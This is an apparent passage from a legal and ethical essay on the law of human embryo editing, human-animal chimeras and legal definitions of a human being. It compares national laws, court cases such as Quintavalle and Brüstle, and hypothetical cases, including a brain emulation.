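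Preventive's plans are less clear. Its executives reportedly said in private that they had found an interested couple with a genetic disease. The founder, Lucas Harrington, told reporters that this was inaccurate and that the company would not bring a baby to term until laboratory work had shown the technique to be safe, according to KQED. Under that promise, the company would decide whether the technique is safe, unless a regulator also had to agree.

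Tie has suggested using state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to treatments the FDA has not approved, to get around the federal rules. The plan looks weak for embryo editing because such laws normally cover only treatments that have passed a first safety trial in humans, and the rider prevents American companies from starting one. A state could write a broader law, but a company that relied on it would still risk breaking federal drug law.

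In 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other organisations in the field called for a ten-year international moratorium, partly in response to the new companies. They cited safety, the lack of medical need, and social and ethical risks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. The call carries weight because the organisations represent thousands of scientists and major biotechnology companies, which might be expected to oppose limits on their own field. Prominent scientists, including the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier, had asked for a temporary halt in 2019, after the He case.

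Supporters of a moratorium can say that it gives researchers time to measure the risks without committing anyone to a permanent answer. But ten years may now be longer than the safety research needs. In June 2026, Dieter Egli's team reported correcting harmful variants of two genes in human embryos with relatively high efficiency, though with a caveat about clinical use. Social questions could take longer to answer, and a moratorium with a fixed end date would expire even if they were unanswered.

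China's 2024 guideline uses conditions instead of a date, which fits the reasons for the halt better, but a court can apply a date more easily than it can decide whether there is "broad social consensus". A legislator could combine the two in a criminal ban that parliament must review after ten years and that continues unless parliament votes to change it. A moratorium declared by professional societies alone has a more basic weakness. Societies can expel members and influence journals, but a privately funded startup need not belong to any of them.

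### An edited birth in a country without a ban

Companies can also move to avoid a ban. Wang and colleagues describe "innovation arbitrage", in which innovators choose the country with the most convenient rules and some governments delay regulation to attract them. Particle News' *Altman, Mulherin and Armstrong back 30 million embryo editing startup Preventive* says the company was looking at countries that permit embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates. The report is thinly sourced, but the legal opportunity exists for any company.

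Suppose an American company pays for a gene-edited birth in a country that has no law on the practice. A geneticist in Berlin designs the edit, a doctor from London transfers the embryo, and the parents come from Toronto. The baby is healthy and flies home with them.

The doctor has not broken British law, which prohibits placing the embryo in a woman in the United Kingdom but not abroad. The parents have not broken Canadian law, because nobody altered the embryo in Canada. The US budget rider does not apply, because the company made no application to the FDA and treated no one in the United States.

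Only the geneticist might be criminally liable. Under the German Criminal Code, someone who helps from Germany with an act abroad can be guilty even if the act was legal where it happened. If she had travelled to the clinic and edited the embryo herself, she would probably not have been liable, because German law covers what German citizens do abroad only if it is also a crime there. Lawmakers can hardly have intended to punish someone for helping from Germany but not for doing the editing abroad.

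A company that funds a gene-edited birth is in the strongest legal position, though the birth would not have happened without its money. Most of these laws cover what a scientist or doctor does with an embryo. An investor may be guilty as an accomplice if the main act was a crime, but prosecutors must then prove what the investor knew. In He's case, the court punished three members of the team. His research had public funding from a Shenzhen science commission, according to The Hastings Center, and BMJ reports that he owned or held large stakes in at least seven gene companies with government and private investment. There is no sign that his funders knew about the pregnancies, and the law at the time did not require anyone to ask.

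Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act is a model for a wider offence because it prohibits certain acts and also bans paying for, offering or advertising them. If Canada extended the payment ban to acts performed abroad, it could prosecute an organiser in Toronto even if the clinic was in another country. France already applies its criminal laws on cloning and eugenics to its citizens abroad.

Legislators should be more careful about punishing parents. Parents are easier to find than investors because they return home with the child, but imprisoning them would also punish the child, and they may have been desperate or badly informed. Making it an offence to organise, finance or perform the procedure for profit would remove most of the incentive without making the family the main target.

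### Finding out before the birth

The Chinese authorities learned of He's experiment from the media and from He himself. By then the twins had been born and another woman was pregnant. No court could have prevented the third child's birth without violating the mother's rights, which would have been a far more serious violation than He's. After a pregnancy begins, enforcing a ban can punish the offender and deter others, but it cannot prevent the birth, which was the legislators' aim.

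An earlier check would have to take place in the clinic. Every embryo transfer involves a laboratory that stores the embryos and a doctor who implants them. The law could require the laboratory to record anything done to each embryo and to certify to the doctor that no one had edited it. The doctors He's team deceived had no such certificate to ask for. A forger could fake the certificate, as He faked the ethics approval, but he would need help from the laboratory staff, and each additional participant might report him.

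Public registers help less, because a researcher who plans a secret pregnancy will not register it. The World Health Organization's register of genome-editing trials held only 130 records by late 2022. Since the He case, scientists have also asked for an international body that would take reports of suspicious work, but Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that governments had not created one.

Patients may report illegal gene editing less often than legislators expect. Li surveyed 1,080 people in China and found that the share who knew of the He case ranged from 12 per cent in the least educated group to 44 per cent in the most educated. Couples who have never heard of the case may not realise that a doctor is offering them something illegal. Li also warns that investigators have trouble collecting evidence from such specialised experiments, and that because several agencies share supervision,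 each may leave a case to another.

Gene editing can be hard to prove even after the birth. A corrected gene may be identical to the version that most people carry, so the child's DNA alone may not reveal an edit. Investigators would have to compare it with the parents' DNA. If both parents have two faulty copies of a gene and their child has a normal one, editing is a likely explanation, though a donated egg or sperm or a rare mutation could also explain it. The state might therefore need a genetic sample from the child, who has done nothing wrong, to convict the doctor.

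### Protecting the child from the case

Publicity is a further danger to the children. People around the world knew of the twins within days of He's announcement, though only by the pseudonyms Lulu and Nana. The Shenzhen court closed the trial to the public to protect the privacy of those involved, and the Guangdong government said it would keep the twins under medical observation. Both decisions were sensible, but medical observation makes the twins' privacy harder to protect, because every doctor who examines them for signs of harm may learn who they are.

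If the children's identities became public, people could discriminate against them for their edited genes or for their father's HIV. Li cites a study of 92 discrimination cases in Chinese courts between 2000 and 2011. Carriers of hepatitis B brought 41 of the cases, carriers of HIV brought four, and one concerned a job applicant or employee with a disease gene.

Progress Educational Trust's *Jailed scientist Dr He Jiankui should be made 'responsible' for children* reports that Lei and Qiu later proposed making He financially, morally and legally responsible for the children's health and wellbeing. He should pay, since he created the risk for his own benefit. But giving him a role in the children's care would tie them to the man who experimented on them, and he might go bankrupt or return to prison. A court could instead order the offender and any company behind him to pay into an independent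 fund. The fund would cover the children's medical care for life, and the family could decide how much monitoring to accept and whom to tell.

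## Drawing the boundary between human and animal

An edited or cloned child would plainly be human, but scientists can also make embryos that mix human and animal cells, and it is less clear whether those are human. China's 2021 offence touches on this problem because it covers implanting edited or cloned human embryos in animals. Several other countries regulate the mixing of human and animal cells itself, often under laws that predate the experiments they now govern.

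A chimera contains whole cells from two or more organisms, so each cell in a human-animal chimera is either human or animal. In a hybrid, such as an embryo made from a human egg and an animal's sperm, every cell carries DNA from both species.

A drafter has to decide whether to regulate adding animal cells to a human embryo, adding human cells to an animal embryo, or both. The law can restrict making the embryo, growing it in a dish, transferring it to a uterus or letting it be born. It can also set stricter rules for some tissues than for others. Human cells in a pig's kidney trouble few people, but human cells in its brain might change what it can think or feel, and those in its ovaries or testes might become human eggs or sperm.

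### What scientists have made so far

Most of this research aims to relieve the shortage of organs for transplant. Koplin and Savulescu (2019), in *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras*, describe how scientists edit an animal embryo so that it cannot grow a particular organ, then add human stem cells, which may grow the organ instead. The stem cells can be made from the patient's own skin or blood cells, reprogrammed to behave like the cells of an early embryo. The patient might then not need lifelong drugs to prevent rejection.

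The method worked between rodents in 2010, when scientists grew a rat pancreas in a mouse. Human cells have been harder to use. In 2017, the Salk Institute in California reported pig foetuses that contained only small numbers of human cells after 28 days.

Tao Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Chimeric contribution of human extended pluripotent stem cells to monkey embryos ex vivo*, used a closer relative of humans, the macaque. They injected 25 human stem cells into each of a large batch of six-day-old embryos. A day later, 132 embryos contained human cells. After ten days, 103 were still developing, but by day 19 only three were alive. The experiment showed that human cells can survive and multiply among monkey cells, but because the team kept all the embryos in dishes, it did not show what kind of animal would result.

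Jiaowei Wang and colleagues (2023) came closer to producing an organ in *Generation of a humanized mesonephros in pigs from induced pluripotent stem cells via embryo complementation*. They disabled two genes that pigs need to form kidneys, added human cells and transferred 1,820 embryos to 13 sows. They recovered five embryos for analysis after 25 or 28 days. Human cells made up 50 to 60 per cent of the early kidneys. The team found very few human cells in the brain and spinal cord, and none in the tissue that becomes ovaries or testes. Five embryos are too few to prove that human cells will always be rare or absent in those tissues.

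A usable organ is still some way off. Monavista Daily's *Японские учёные вырастили почки крысы в эмбрионах мышей в ходе эксперимента* (June 2026) reported that Japanese scientists had begun growing rat kidneys in mouse embryos, but that the embryos died before birth.

Meanwhile, doctors have made progress with pigs that contain no human cells. *Molly Falco marks one year off dialysis with a gene-edited pig kidney* (Kroll, 2026) describes a 58-year-old patient from New Hampshire who reached the one-year mark in November. If such transplants keep working, scientists will find it harder to argue that patients need chimeras, although an organ grown from the patient's own cells might still be less likely to be rejected.

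*Human brain tissue grows and connects inside engineered mice* (Delange, 2026) describes the recent result that matters most for the law. Scientists implanted human brain organoids in mice they had engineered to lack a cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain, and the human tissue grew and connected with the animals' nervous systems. This is not evidence that the mice think like people. But a law that regulates only mixed embryos would not apply, because the scientists implanted tissue in mice instead of adding cells to embryos.

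### Which way the cells move

Most of these laws are much stricter about adding animal cells to human embryos than about the reverse.

| Law | Animal cells into a human embryo | Human cells into an animal embryo |
|---|---|---|
| France | Prohibited | Allowed; scientists must declare the project if they plan to transfer the embryo to an animal |
| Germany | A crime, with up to five years in prison | Not covered |
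| Canada | A crime, with up to ten years in prison | Not covered, but the main public funders refuse to pay for it |
| United Kingdom | Allowed under licence for up to 14 days, with no transfer to a woman or an animal | The same rules, unless animal DNA predominates |
| Japan | Transfer to a uterus prohibited | Allowed under conditions, including transfer to an animal and possibly birth |
| Louisiana and Arizona | A crime if it makes the embryo's species uncertain | A crime if the animal has a mostly human brain or develops human eggs or sperm |

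Koplin and Savulescu suggest that the imbalance arose because legislators were thinking about research on human embryos and did not foresee what scientists would do with stem cells. Swiss law, for example, forbids adding human embryonic stem cells to an animal embryo, but scientists can use reprogrammed adult cells instead, which Swiss legislators had not anticipated.

Section 7 of Germany's Embryo Protection Act, which Reich (2008), in *Genetische Chimaerenbildung*, quotes, prohibits three ways of mixing:

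- combining embryos with different genetic information, if at least one of them is human;
- joining to a human embryo a cell that has different genetic information and can develop with it;
- fertilising a human egg with animal sperm, or an animal egg with human sperm.

This act bans making a chimera only when a scientist uses a human embryo, although Raposo (2021), in *The new Japanese regulation on human/non-human chimeras*, writes that it bans chimeras of any kind. Reich notes that section 7 also would not cover British experiments in which scientists put human cell nuclei into animal eggs, because neither a nucleus nor an egg is an embryo and no fertilisation takes place.

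Under the rule on joining cells, which does not mention animals, a scientist who adds a cell from one human embryo to another commits the same offence as one who adds a cell from a mouse. Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act also defines a chimera to include a human embryo with cells from several humans. A wish to keep humans and animals apart cannot explain these provisions.

Britain allows human and animal material to be mixed in embryos under licence. Its law recognises several kinds of "human admixed embryo", including human embryos with added animal cells and any other mixed embryo in which animal DNA is "not predominant". Raposo objects that the law doesn't define "predominant", so it could mean more than half or a much larger share. If animal DNA predominates, the embryo falls outside the fertility regulator's powers, and the scientist only has to follow other rules, such as those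 on animal experiments.

France banned "chimeric" embryos in 2011, but Bioy records a disagreement about whether the ban covered animal embryos, since it appeared in a chapter on human reproduction. French teams were already adding reprogrammed human cells to rabbit and macaque embryos. The ban in the French Parliament's *LOI no 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021 relative à la bioéthique* (2021) applies only to adding other species' cells to a human embryo, so it doesn't cover animal embryos or the addition of cells from another human.

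A French scientist who wants to put human stem cells into an animal embryo and transfer it to a female must first declare the project to the Agence de la biomédecine. The agency's director must object if the project breaches the principles in Articles 16 to 16-8 of the Civil Code, but must first obtain an opinion, which is made public, from the agency's advisory council. If the director does not object in time, the work may begin. Anyone who skips the declaration risks two years in prison and a €30,000 fine, far less than the thirty years for cloning. Parliament did not add either kind of mixing to the crimes against the human species.

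Deputies who unsuccessfully challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel argued that putting human cells into animal embryos damaged "the distinction between man and animal" (Laffaille, 2022, *Recherches sur l'embryon, droit, éthique*).

Japan made the largest change. *Ethical acceptability of research on human-animal chimeric embryos* (Mizuno, Akutsu and Kato, 2015) reports that the country's legislators had feared mixed embryos would blur the boundary between humans and animals and harm human dignity. The 2001 guidelines let scientists grow animal embryos containing human cells for up to 14 days, but not in a uterus. *Human–animal chimeras* recounts that the stem-cell scientist Hiromitsu Nakauchi moved his group to Stanford because he could not pursue growing human organs in pigs in Japan.

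In March 2019, Japan dropped the 14-day limit and the ban on transfer to an animal. It also lifted its ban on making chimeras with human brain cells, after a ministry study found it very unlikely that the animals would acquire human brain functions. How long a project may continue now depends on its purpose, the animal and the organ. Raposo supports the change if regulators scrutinise each project strictly and scientists have no other way to reach an important aim.

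In the United States, Louisiana (2009) and Arizona (2010) made it a crime to create "human-animal hybrids", which both statutes define to include some chimeras. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed similar federal bans, including in 2005, 2016 and 2021, but none has passed. The National Institutes of Health stopped funding much of this research in 2015, but the Salk team continued with private money.

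### Limits by percentage

The French Senate tried to make the 2021 law stricter by requiring that human cells make up less than half of an animal embryo and by banning the birth of chimeras. The final law includes neither limit.

Bioy found the percentage odd because it treated humanity like a shareholding in a company that must remain majority "animal". He also asked what would happen if a chimera were born prematurely. A researcher interviewed by Le Quotidien du Médecin objected on practical grounds that scientists can measure the share of human cells only after making the chimera, so nobody could know in advance whether an experiment was legal.

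That is a serious problem for a criminal offence, although a regulator could reduce it by requiring scientists to examine early foetuses before allowing any births. A single percentage for the whole body is also the wrong measure. A pig with two human kidneys and no other human cells is much less worrying than one with far fewer human cells, all in its brain. *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research*, a 2026 review, still lists as an open question the share of human cells at which an ethical problem begins. Drafters would do better to name the tissues that concern them.

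### The argument from moral confusion

The philosophers Jason Scott Robert and Françoise Baylis looked for a reason to object to such mixing that did not depend on a fixed human essence. In *Crossing Species Boundaries* (2003), they argued roughly as follows:

1. There is no fixed biological line between humans and other animals.
2. People nevertheless treat the line as fixed and base their obligations on it. They eat animals and experiment on them, but think it monstrous to do the same to humans.
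3. If a creature were partly human, people would not know which obligations they owed it.
4. They might also begin to doubt how they treat ordinary animals.
5. This confusion may be what people really fear when they object to crossing species boundaries.

Robert and Baylis's argument explains why a legislator might want a clear line even if none exists in nature. They did not claim to have proved that such crossings are wrong.

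Robert and Baylis accept that biology has no sharp line between humans and animals, so they are not refuted by examples of the line being blurred. Critics often point out that surgeons put pig valves in human hearts, and that some people are natural chimeras because they absorbed cells from a twin before birth. These examples are more useful as evidence about people's reactions, since nobody wonders whether a patient with a pig valve is human. A monkey with a largely human brain would be much harder to classify.

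Koplin and Savulescu challenge the second step. They ask why people should preserve the belief that only humans have full moral status. In their view, moral status depends on capacities such as sentience (the ability to feel), autonomy and self-consciousness. The confusion might even do some good if a chimera made people reconsider how they treat pigs.

If the chosen capacity is autonomy, their reply has the same problem with newborn babies as Renaut's definition of humanity. Sentience is safer because babies can feel, and so can most people with severe cognitive disabilities. A legislator can also protect a chimera on the ground that it can suffer, without making any human's rights depend on a test. The argument from confusion is a good reason to settle how scientists must treat such animals before they create them, but a weak reason to ban all mixing. The legal rights a chimera would have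 after birth are a separate question.

Scientists may never produce an animal with human-like self-consciousness. Hyun (2016), in *What's Wrong with Human/Nonhuman Chimera Research?*, points out that human self-consciousness takes years to develop, even in children with wholly human brains, and needs the right upbringing. He calls it "anthropocentric arrogance" to assume that human cells would improve an animal's mind. His argument is persuasive for pigs with a few stray human cells, but it is less reassuring about harm, since an animal does not need human self-consciousness to suffer more than its keepers realise. In one experiment that Koplin and Savulescu cite, mice with human glial cells, which support neurons, learned and remembered better than other mice and were more easily conditioned to fear.

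Koplin and Savulescu would therefore either allow chimeras to be born if human cells do not contribute significantly to the brain, or forbid experiments on them until someone has assessed their moral status. They admit the assessment would be difficult, because philosophers disagree about what to look for and the animal cannot describe its experience. They would give the animal the highest moral status it might realistically have. Restricting human cells in the brain is easier to enforce, but it would prevent some research on brain disease.

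### A pig with a human kidney

Suppose a scientist takes skin cells from a patient with kidney failure and reprogrammes them into stem cells. She adds them to a pig embryo that cannot grow kidneys of its own, then transfers the embryo to a sow. She wants the piglet to be born so that a surgeon can transplant its kidney.

In Germany, she commits no offence under section 7 at any stage, because she has used reprogrammed skin cells rather than a human embryo. This would be true even if human cells unexpectedly formed most of the piglet's brain. The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) examined such mixtures in *Mensch-Tier-Mischwesen in der Forschung* (2011). According to Koplin and Savulescu, it recommended banning chimeras that can form human eggs or sperm and restricting those with human brain cells, particularly in primates.

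**United Kingdom.** The law's treatment of the embryo depends on whether pig DNA predominates. It almost certainly does when she adds a few human cells, so she may transfer the embryo to the sow if she has permission for the animal experiment. If human cells later multiplied until they outnumbered the pig's, the law would not clearly settle whether the foetus had become a human admixed embryo, but the embryo would have been mostly pig when she transferred it.

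In France, she must declare the project and wait. The law sets no maximum for human cells and does not forbid the birth. The director could still object that the project harmed the integrity of the human species, because Article 16-4 is among the principles the agency must apply. This is one of the few places where an official could use that phrase to stop an experiment without anyone having to define a crime. But the director would need to explain how a kidney in a pig harms humankind, and a court might well find the explanation weak.

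In Louisiana, she may proceed unless she engineers the pig to have a mostly human brain or to develop human eggs or sperm. If a few human cells reach the testes by accident, a prosecutor would have to prove that they became human sperm and that she knowingly created such an animal. She could avoid most of the danger by sterilising the pig or keeping it away from other pigs. The International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines, which *Comparison of the 2021 International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) guidelines* compares with Japan's rules, do not allow scientists to breed chimeras that might form human eggs or sperm.

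Now suppose she adds one pig cell to a leftover human embryo, grows it for five days and destroys it. In Germany she could go to prison for up to five years, and France prohibits the experiment too. Britain could license it. In Louisiana, a prosecutor would have to show that one pig cell had made the embryo's species uncertain, which seems unlikely.

### The embryo, the species or public feeling?

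If the aim is to protect the human species from mixing, the piglet should be a greater concern than the five-day embryo, because only the piglet could live, breed or have a partly human mind. German and Canadian laws have the opposite priority and mainly protect the human embryo from interference, including the addition of other human cells.

The French ban is closer to a species rule because it applies only to cells from other species. But France lets scientists put human cells into animals without a fixed limit, so the ban protects human embryos from animal cells more than it protects a boundary between humans and animals. Louisiana and Arizona come closest to defending the species, since their laws depend on whether an embryo still belongs to it and whether an animal has acquired a human brain or human reproductive cells. The first test is a poor basis for a crime because biologists do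 not agree on what a species is.

Public feeling explains many of the other restrictions. The Senate's proposed ban on births and Japan's former ban on human brain cells responded more to the prospect of a disturbing creature than to any known injury. Such feelings justify caution, but they can lead legislators to neglect the animal's welfare. Bossu (2021), in *Bioéthique et esprit de la loi*, a critique of the French law, asks whether anyone had considered what an animal might suffer by carrying another species' organ. Ishii (2026), in *Beyond human dignity concerns*, finds that American, Japanese and Chinese policies generally require measures against chimeras that might acquire human-like dignity or impair human dignity, but differ widely in their concern for animals' wellbeing.

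Appeals to dignity also need more explanation than they usually get. Palacios-González (2015), in *Human dignity and the creation of human–nonhuman chimeras*, argues that the usual dignity objections to chimeras with human-like minds would apply equally to chimeras made from two humans. If so, mixing species cannot be what makes creating these chimeras wrong.

A better law would apply in both directions, regardless of where the cells came from. It would require approval for transferring a mixed embryo to a uterus or putting human brain tissue into an animal, and it would prohibit breeding from animals that might produce human eggs or sperm. The regulator could demand evidence from early foetuses showing where the human cells go, and stricter safeguards for primates. The scientist with the pig could continue her work if she kept human cells out of its brain, and she would not risk prison for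 a single pig cell in a dish.

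## Deciding who counts as a human being in law

A pig with one human kidney is still a pig, but a court would find it harder to classify an animal born with a largely human brain. The court would have few legal definitions of a human being to rely on. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives rights to "everyone" and "all human beings" without defining either term. The states that negotiated the Oviedo Convention could not agree on definitions of "everyone" and "human being", so they left them to national law.

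National law often leaves the term undefined too. Article 16 of the French Civil Code guarantees respect for the human being from the beginning of its life, but does not define either the human being or the beginning of its life. Catherine (2006), in *L'assimilation de l'embryon à l'enfant ?*, calls the notion "mysterious". She also distinguishes two ideas of dignity in French law, the value of a unique individual, which supports that individual's rights, and the value of a member of the species, which can limit them. A judge who protects an embryo on the second basis does so for humanity's sake rather than the embryo's.

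### Birth, species, origin and potential

Existing definitions rely on four facts, often in combination. The oldest is birth. Under the born-alive rule of English common law, a killing is murder only if the victim had been born alive. French law requires a child to be born alive and viable, meaning able to survive. Catherine describes an exception, inherited from Roman law, that lets a child acquire rights retroactively, from before birth. A child whose father dies during the pregnancy can therefore inherit from him if later born alive and viable.

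Bioy lists three categories in French law: the person, who has been born; the human being, who is in the womb; and the "human thing", which is in a laboratory dish. An embryo goes from "human thing" to human being when a doctor transfers it to a uterus, although the embryo itself has not changed.

The United States adds a species test. Under 1 U.S.C. § 8, which Congress enacted in 2002, the words "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" in federal law include every infant of "the species homo sapiens" who is born alive. An infant counts as born alive if it breathes or has a heartbeat, a pulsating umbilical cord or a definite movement of voluntary muscles. A baby who is born much too early to survive but breathes for a few minutes is therefore a person in US federal law, but probably not in French law.

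Congress did not define *Homo sapiens*. Because it used the word "include", the section guarantees that newborn babies count as persons without excluding anyone else.

Some legal definitions depend on a being's origin, meaning how it came into existence, or its potential, meaning what it can become. Germany's Embryo Protection Act uses both criteria. It defines an embryo as a fertilised human egg capable of development, and includes any cell taken from an embryo that could itself grow into a complete individual. These criteria mostly determine which embryos the law protects. Legal personhood depends mostly on birth and species, so an embryo can be protected without having a person's rights.

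### Cloned embryos and Parliament's purpose

British law once defined embryos by how they were created. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 applied to "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and made it a crime to create or keep one outside the body without a licence. The cloning method that produced Dolly the sheep involves no fertilisation, so on a literal reading the Act did not apply to cloned human embryos.

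The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, asked the courts to adopt that reading even though it opposed cloning. The group hoped to force Parliament into a complete ban, according to *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* (Pattinson and Kind, 2017). The High Court agreed with the group in November 2001. Days later, a minister told Parliament that the government had relied on advice that judges would consider the purpose of the Act "rather than look literally at the words used" (Hansard, 2001). Parliament quickly banned reproductive cloning in a separate Act, and the government won its appeal.

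The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed that result in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). Its reasoning was roughly this:

1. Parliament wanted to regulate live human embryos outside the body comprehensively, however scientists created them.
2. In 1990 it did not realise that an embryo could exist without fertilisation, so it was not choosing between fertilised embryos and cloned ones.
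3. The words about fertilisation therefore fixed the time at which protection began and did not exclude other methods.
4. A cloned embryo is a live human embryo in the ordinary sense of the words, so the Act covers it.

The second step is open to challenge. Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* points out that the Warnock Report of 1984, on which the 1990 Act was based, had already discussed making embryos by replacing a nucleus. Parliament could have known about the possibility and still chosen to write "fertilisation". This objection is weaker against the first step. The Act prohibited replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, so it is hard to believe that Parliament wanted to leave similar experiments unregulated.

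The more serious worry is about criminal law. Kelly (2024), in *Applying Laws Across Time*, distinguishes between straining a statute's meaning and treating the statute as if Parliament had used different words. Judges who do the latter may be unfair to people who relied on what the statute appeared to say. In *Quintavalle* nobody was on trial, and the government had made its view public. The legality principle would have given a scientist charged with cloning embryos without a licence a much stronger claim to the literal reading.

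In 2008 Parliament removed the reference to fertilisation. The Act now defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", which is circular but no longer excludes clones.

### From dignity to capacity at the EU court

The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a similar problem in patent law in *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (2011). Oliver Brüstle, a German scientist, had patented a way of making immature nerve cells from embryonic stem cells, which he hoped would help patients with Parkinson's disease. Greenpeace challenged the patent. An EU directive prohibits patents on "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes", but does not define an embryo. The German court that referred the case asked whether the term covered cloned embryos and parthenotes. A parthenote is an unfertilised egg that scientists have stimulated with chemicals or electricity to divide as if fertilised.

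The judges began by reasoning that the EU legislature meant to exclude patents wherever respect for human dignity could be affected (passage reproduced in European Law Blog's *Stem cell research in Brüstle*, 2012). They concluded that "human embryo" needed a wide meaning throughout the EU, covering every human egg from fertilisation, as well as cloned embryos and parthenotes.

Three years later, the court had to reconsider parthenotes. International Stem Cell Corporation had applied for British patents on stem cells and artificial corneas made from them. The company argued that a parthenote could never become a child. A parthenote has no DNA from a father, which mammals need to form the tissues that support a pregnancy, and human parthenotes had developed for only about five days.

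In *International Stem Cell Corporation v Comptroller General of Patents* (2014), the Court of Justice held that an unfertilised egg that has begun to divide is an embryo only if it has "the inherent capacity of developing into a human being". The court explained that the written submissions in *Brüstle* had credited such eggs, known as parthenotes, with this capacity, and it left the British court to check the current science. Minssen and Nordberg, in *Context, outcome and implications of Case C-364/13 International Stem Cell Corporation*, call the result a "crucial limitation" of the *Brüstle* ruling.

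The capacity test is an improvement because scientists can give evidence about it. Dignity may be a good reason to protect embryos, but a judge cannot use it to decide whether a particular cluster of cells is an embryo. The new test is uneven, however, because a fertilised egg counts as an embryo even if a genetic fault will stop it from developing, while an unfertilised egg counts only if it is shown to have the capacity to develop.

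The result of the test also depends on whether a parthenote has been genetically altered. The company had removed from its applications any method of overcoming the parthenote's limits by further genetic manipulation, so the court ruled only on the parthenote "in itself". If another laboratory overcame those limits, its altered parthenotes might count as embryos under the test.

A deeper problem is that the test defines an embryo as something that can become a human being, without defining a human being. Deciding about parthenotes didn't require that definition, but a judge would need it to classify a chimera.

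### Embryo models

Scientists grow embryo models from stem cells. Jackson (2024), in *Regulating embryo models in the UK*, separates models that reproduce only parts of an embryo from "integrated" models, which also contain the tissues that would support it in the womb. An integrated model might in theory implant in a uterus. Researchers value these models because they can be made in very large numbers and used to study the third and fourth weeks of development, which are otherwise very hard to observe.

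A British judge could apply the reasoning in *Quintavalle* and hold that protection does not depend on how a scientist made the embryo. Jackson thinks this would strain the Act, because nobody in 2003 doubted that a cloned embryo was an embryo, whereas most scientists say that an embryo model is not one. The British fertility regulator assumes that the Act does not apply to models, so scientists need no embryo licence and have no time limit. Jackson notes that transferring a model to a woman's uterus would not be illegal, though it would be grossly unethical.

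The government can extend the definition by regulation. But the Act offers no lighter regime for models, so an extension would require all researchers in the field to stop until they obtained the same licences as embryo researchers.

The EU court's capacity test does not solve the problem either. To find out whether a model could become a child, someone would have to try to start a pregnancy with it, which would endanger the woman and any child. Reprogramming also makes potential a less useful criterion. If a skin cell can become a stem cell, and the stem cell can become part of something like an embryo, then almost any cell has some potential to become a human being, yet nobody thinks the law should protect skin cells.

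France's parliamentary science office, OPECST, took a different approach in June 2026. It concluded that embryo models could in principle never be equivalent to embryos, because they come from stem cells rather than the fusion of egg and sperm, and because nobody makes them as part of a plan to have a child. The office recommended keeping the present system, in which scientists declare research on models as they declare other work with stem cells.

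Origin has the practical advantage that an inspector can check it in the laboratory's records. According to Bioy, the government's 2020 bioethics bill also relied on origin, adding "through the fusion of gametes" to the ban on creating embryos for research so that models would fall outside it. But a cloned embryo does not come from the fusion of an egg and a sperm, and the same ban refers to making a "human embryo" by cloning, so French law already recognises embryos with another origin.

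Intention is even less reliable. It separates models from embryos today because no clinic plans to produce a child from one. If a clinic did, the model would be part of a plan to have a child from the beginning, and only its origin would distinguish it from an embryo.

OPECST's own recommendations suggest that origin and intention are not enough to settle an embryo model's status. It wants the law to stop scientists from growing models beyond 21 days, the longest period it would exceptionally allow for embryos. It also wants cell donors to consent specifically to the creation of models. A time limit makes sense if the worry is what a model might develop, but little sense if the model's origin settles its status. A drafter could address that worry by banning the transfer of any model to a uterus and limiting the stage to which it may be grown, without deciding whether it is an embryo.

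If someone broke that ban and a healthy child was born, the definition of an embryo would no longer matter. Like a cloned child, she would be a human being by birth and species, whatever her origin.

### Five difficult beings

The table applies each kind of definition to five beings. Under the definition based on potential, the test is whether the being grew from something with an inherent capacity to become a human being.

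| Being | Birth | Species | Origin in human fertilisation | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited child | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person with brain implants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human-animal chimera, born alive | Born, but the test does not settle whether it is human | Uncertain | Yes if scientists began with a human embryo; no if they began with an animal one | Uncertain |
| Person whose neurons surgeons replace step by step | Yes | Yes, at least while the body is human | Yes | Yes |
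| Upload | No | No | No | No |

The edited child would count as human under every test except one that requires the ability to have children with other humans. That test would exclude the five thousand children with the artificial chromosome and deny them human rights because of a choice their parents made, so a court should rely on descent instead.

A brain implant, however powerful, does not affect whether its user is legally human, because none of the four tests depends on how a person thinks. OPECST recommends banning invasive brain technology outside medicine and research, partly because it fears transhumanism and a divided society. It also warns that devices that anticipate a user's decisions could alter her identity and sense of free will. These are reasons to protect the user, who is still human in law.

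The chimera is the hardest case for existing law. Suppose scientists begin with a pig embryo, and the animal is born with a brain made mostly of human cells. Its birth doesn't show that it is human, since pigs are born too. Its origin and its brain suggest different species, and biologists have no agreed rule for deciding which it belongs to.

A judge would probably treat the chimera as an animal, because it came from an animal embryo and a sow gave birth to it. The second reason is weak, because if a sow somehow carried an ordinary human embryo to term, no sensible judge would treat the baby as an animal. Bans on making or breeding some chimeras reduce the chance that a court will face this question, but they don't settle it.

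Suppose the fourth being is a woman whose neurons surgeons replace one at a time, over ten years, with electronic parts that do the same work. She still talks, works and recognises her children. Her birth and origin are facts about the past, so no operation can remove them, and the rest of her body remains human.

She would not be legally dead either. US states generally define death as the irreversible end of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Her heart is still beating and her brain is still working, though with different parts. A lawyer could argue that the functions of her original brain have ended, but there was no day on which a doctor could have declared her dead. The law would almost certainly regard her as the same person throughout.

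### An upload in present law

An upload might think exactly as this woman does, but it would fail every test she passes. Nobody has made one yet, so lawyers have to work out its legal status from ordinary rules on death, property and personhood.

Suppose a company scans a retired teacher's brain without harming her, then runs an emulation that remembers her life and insists that it is her. The teacher keeps her house, marriage, vote and debts, because she is still alive and the scan doesn't transfer them. The emulation gets none of these. It cannot own money or make a contract in its own name, and deleting it would not be murder. The teacher might be able to stop the company by using her own rights under her contract or, if the emulation contains her personal data, under data protection law.

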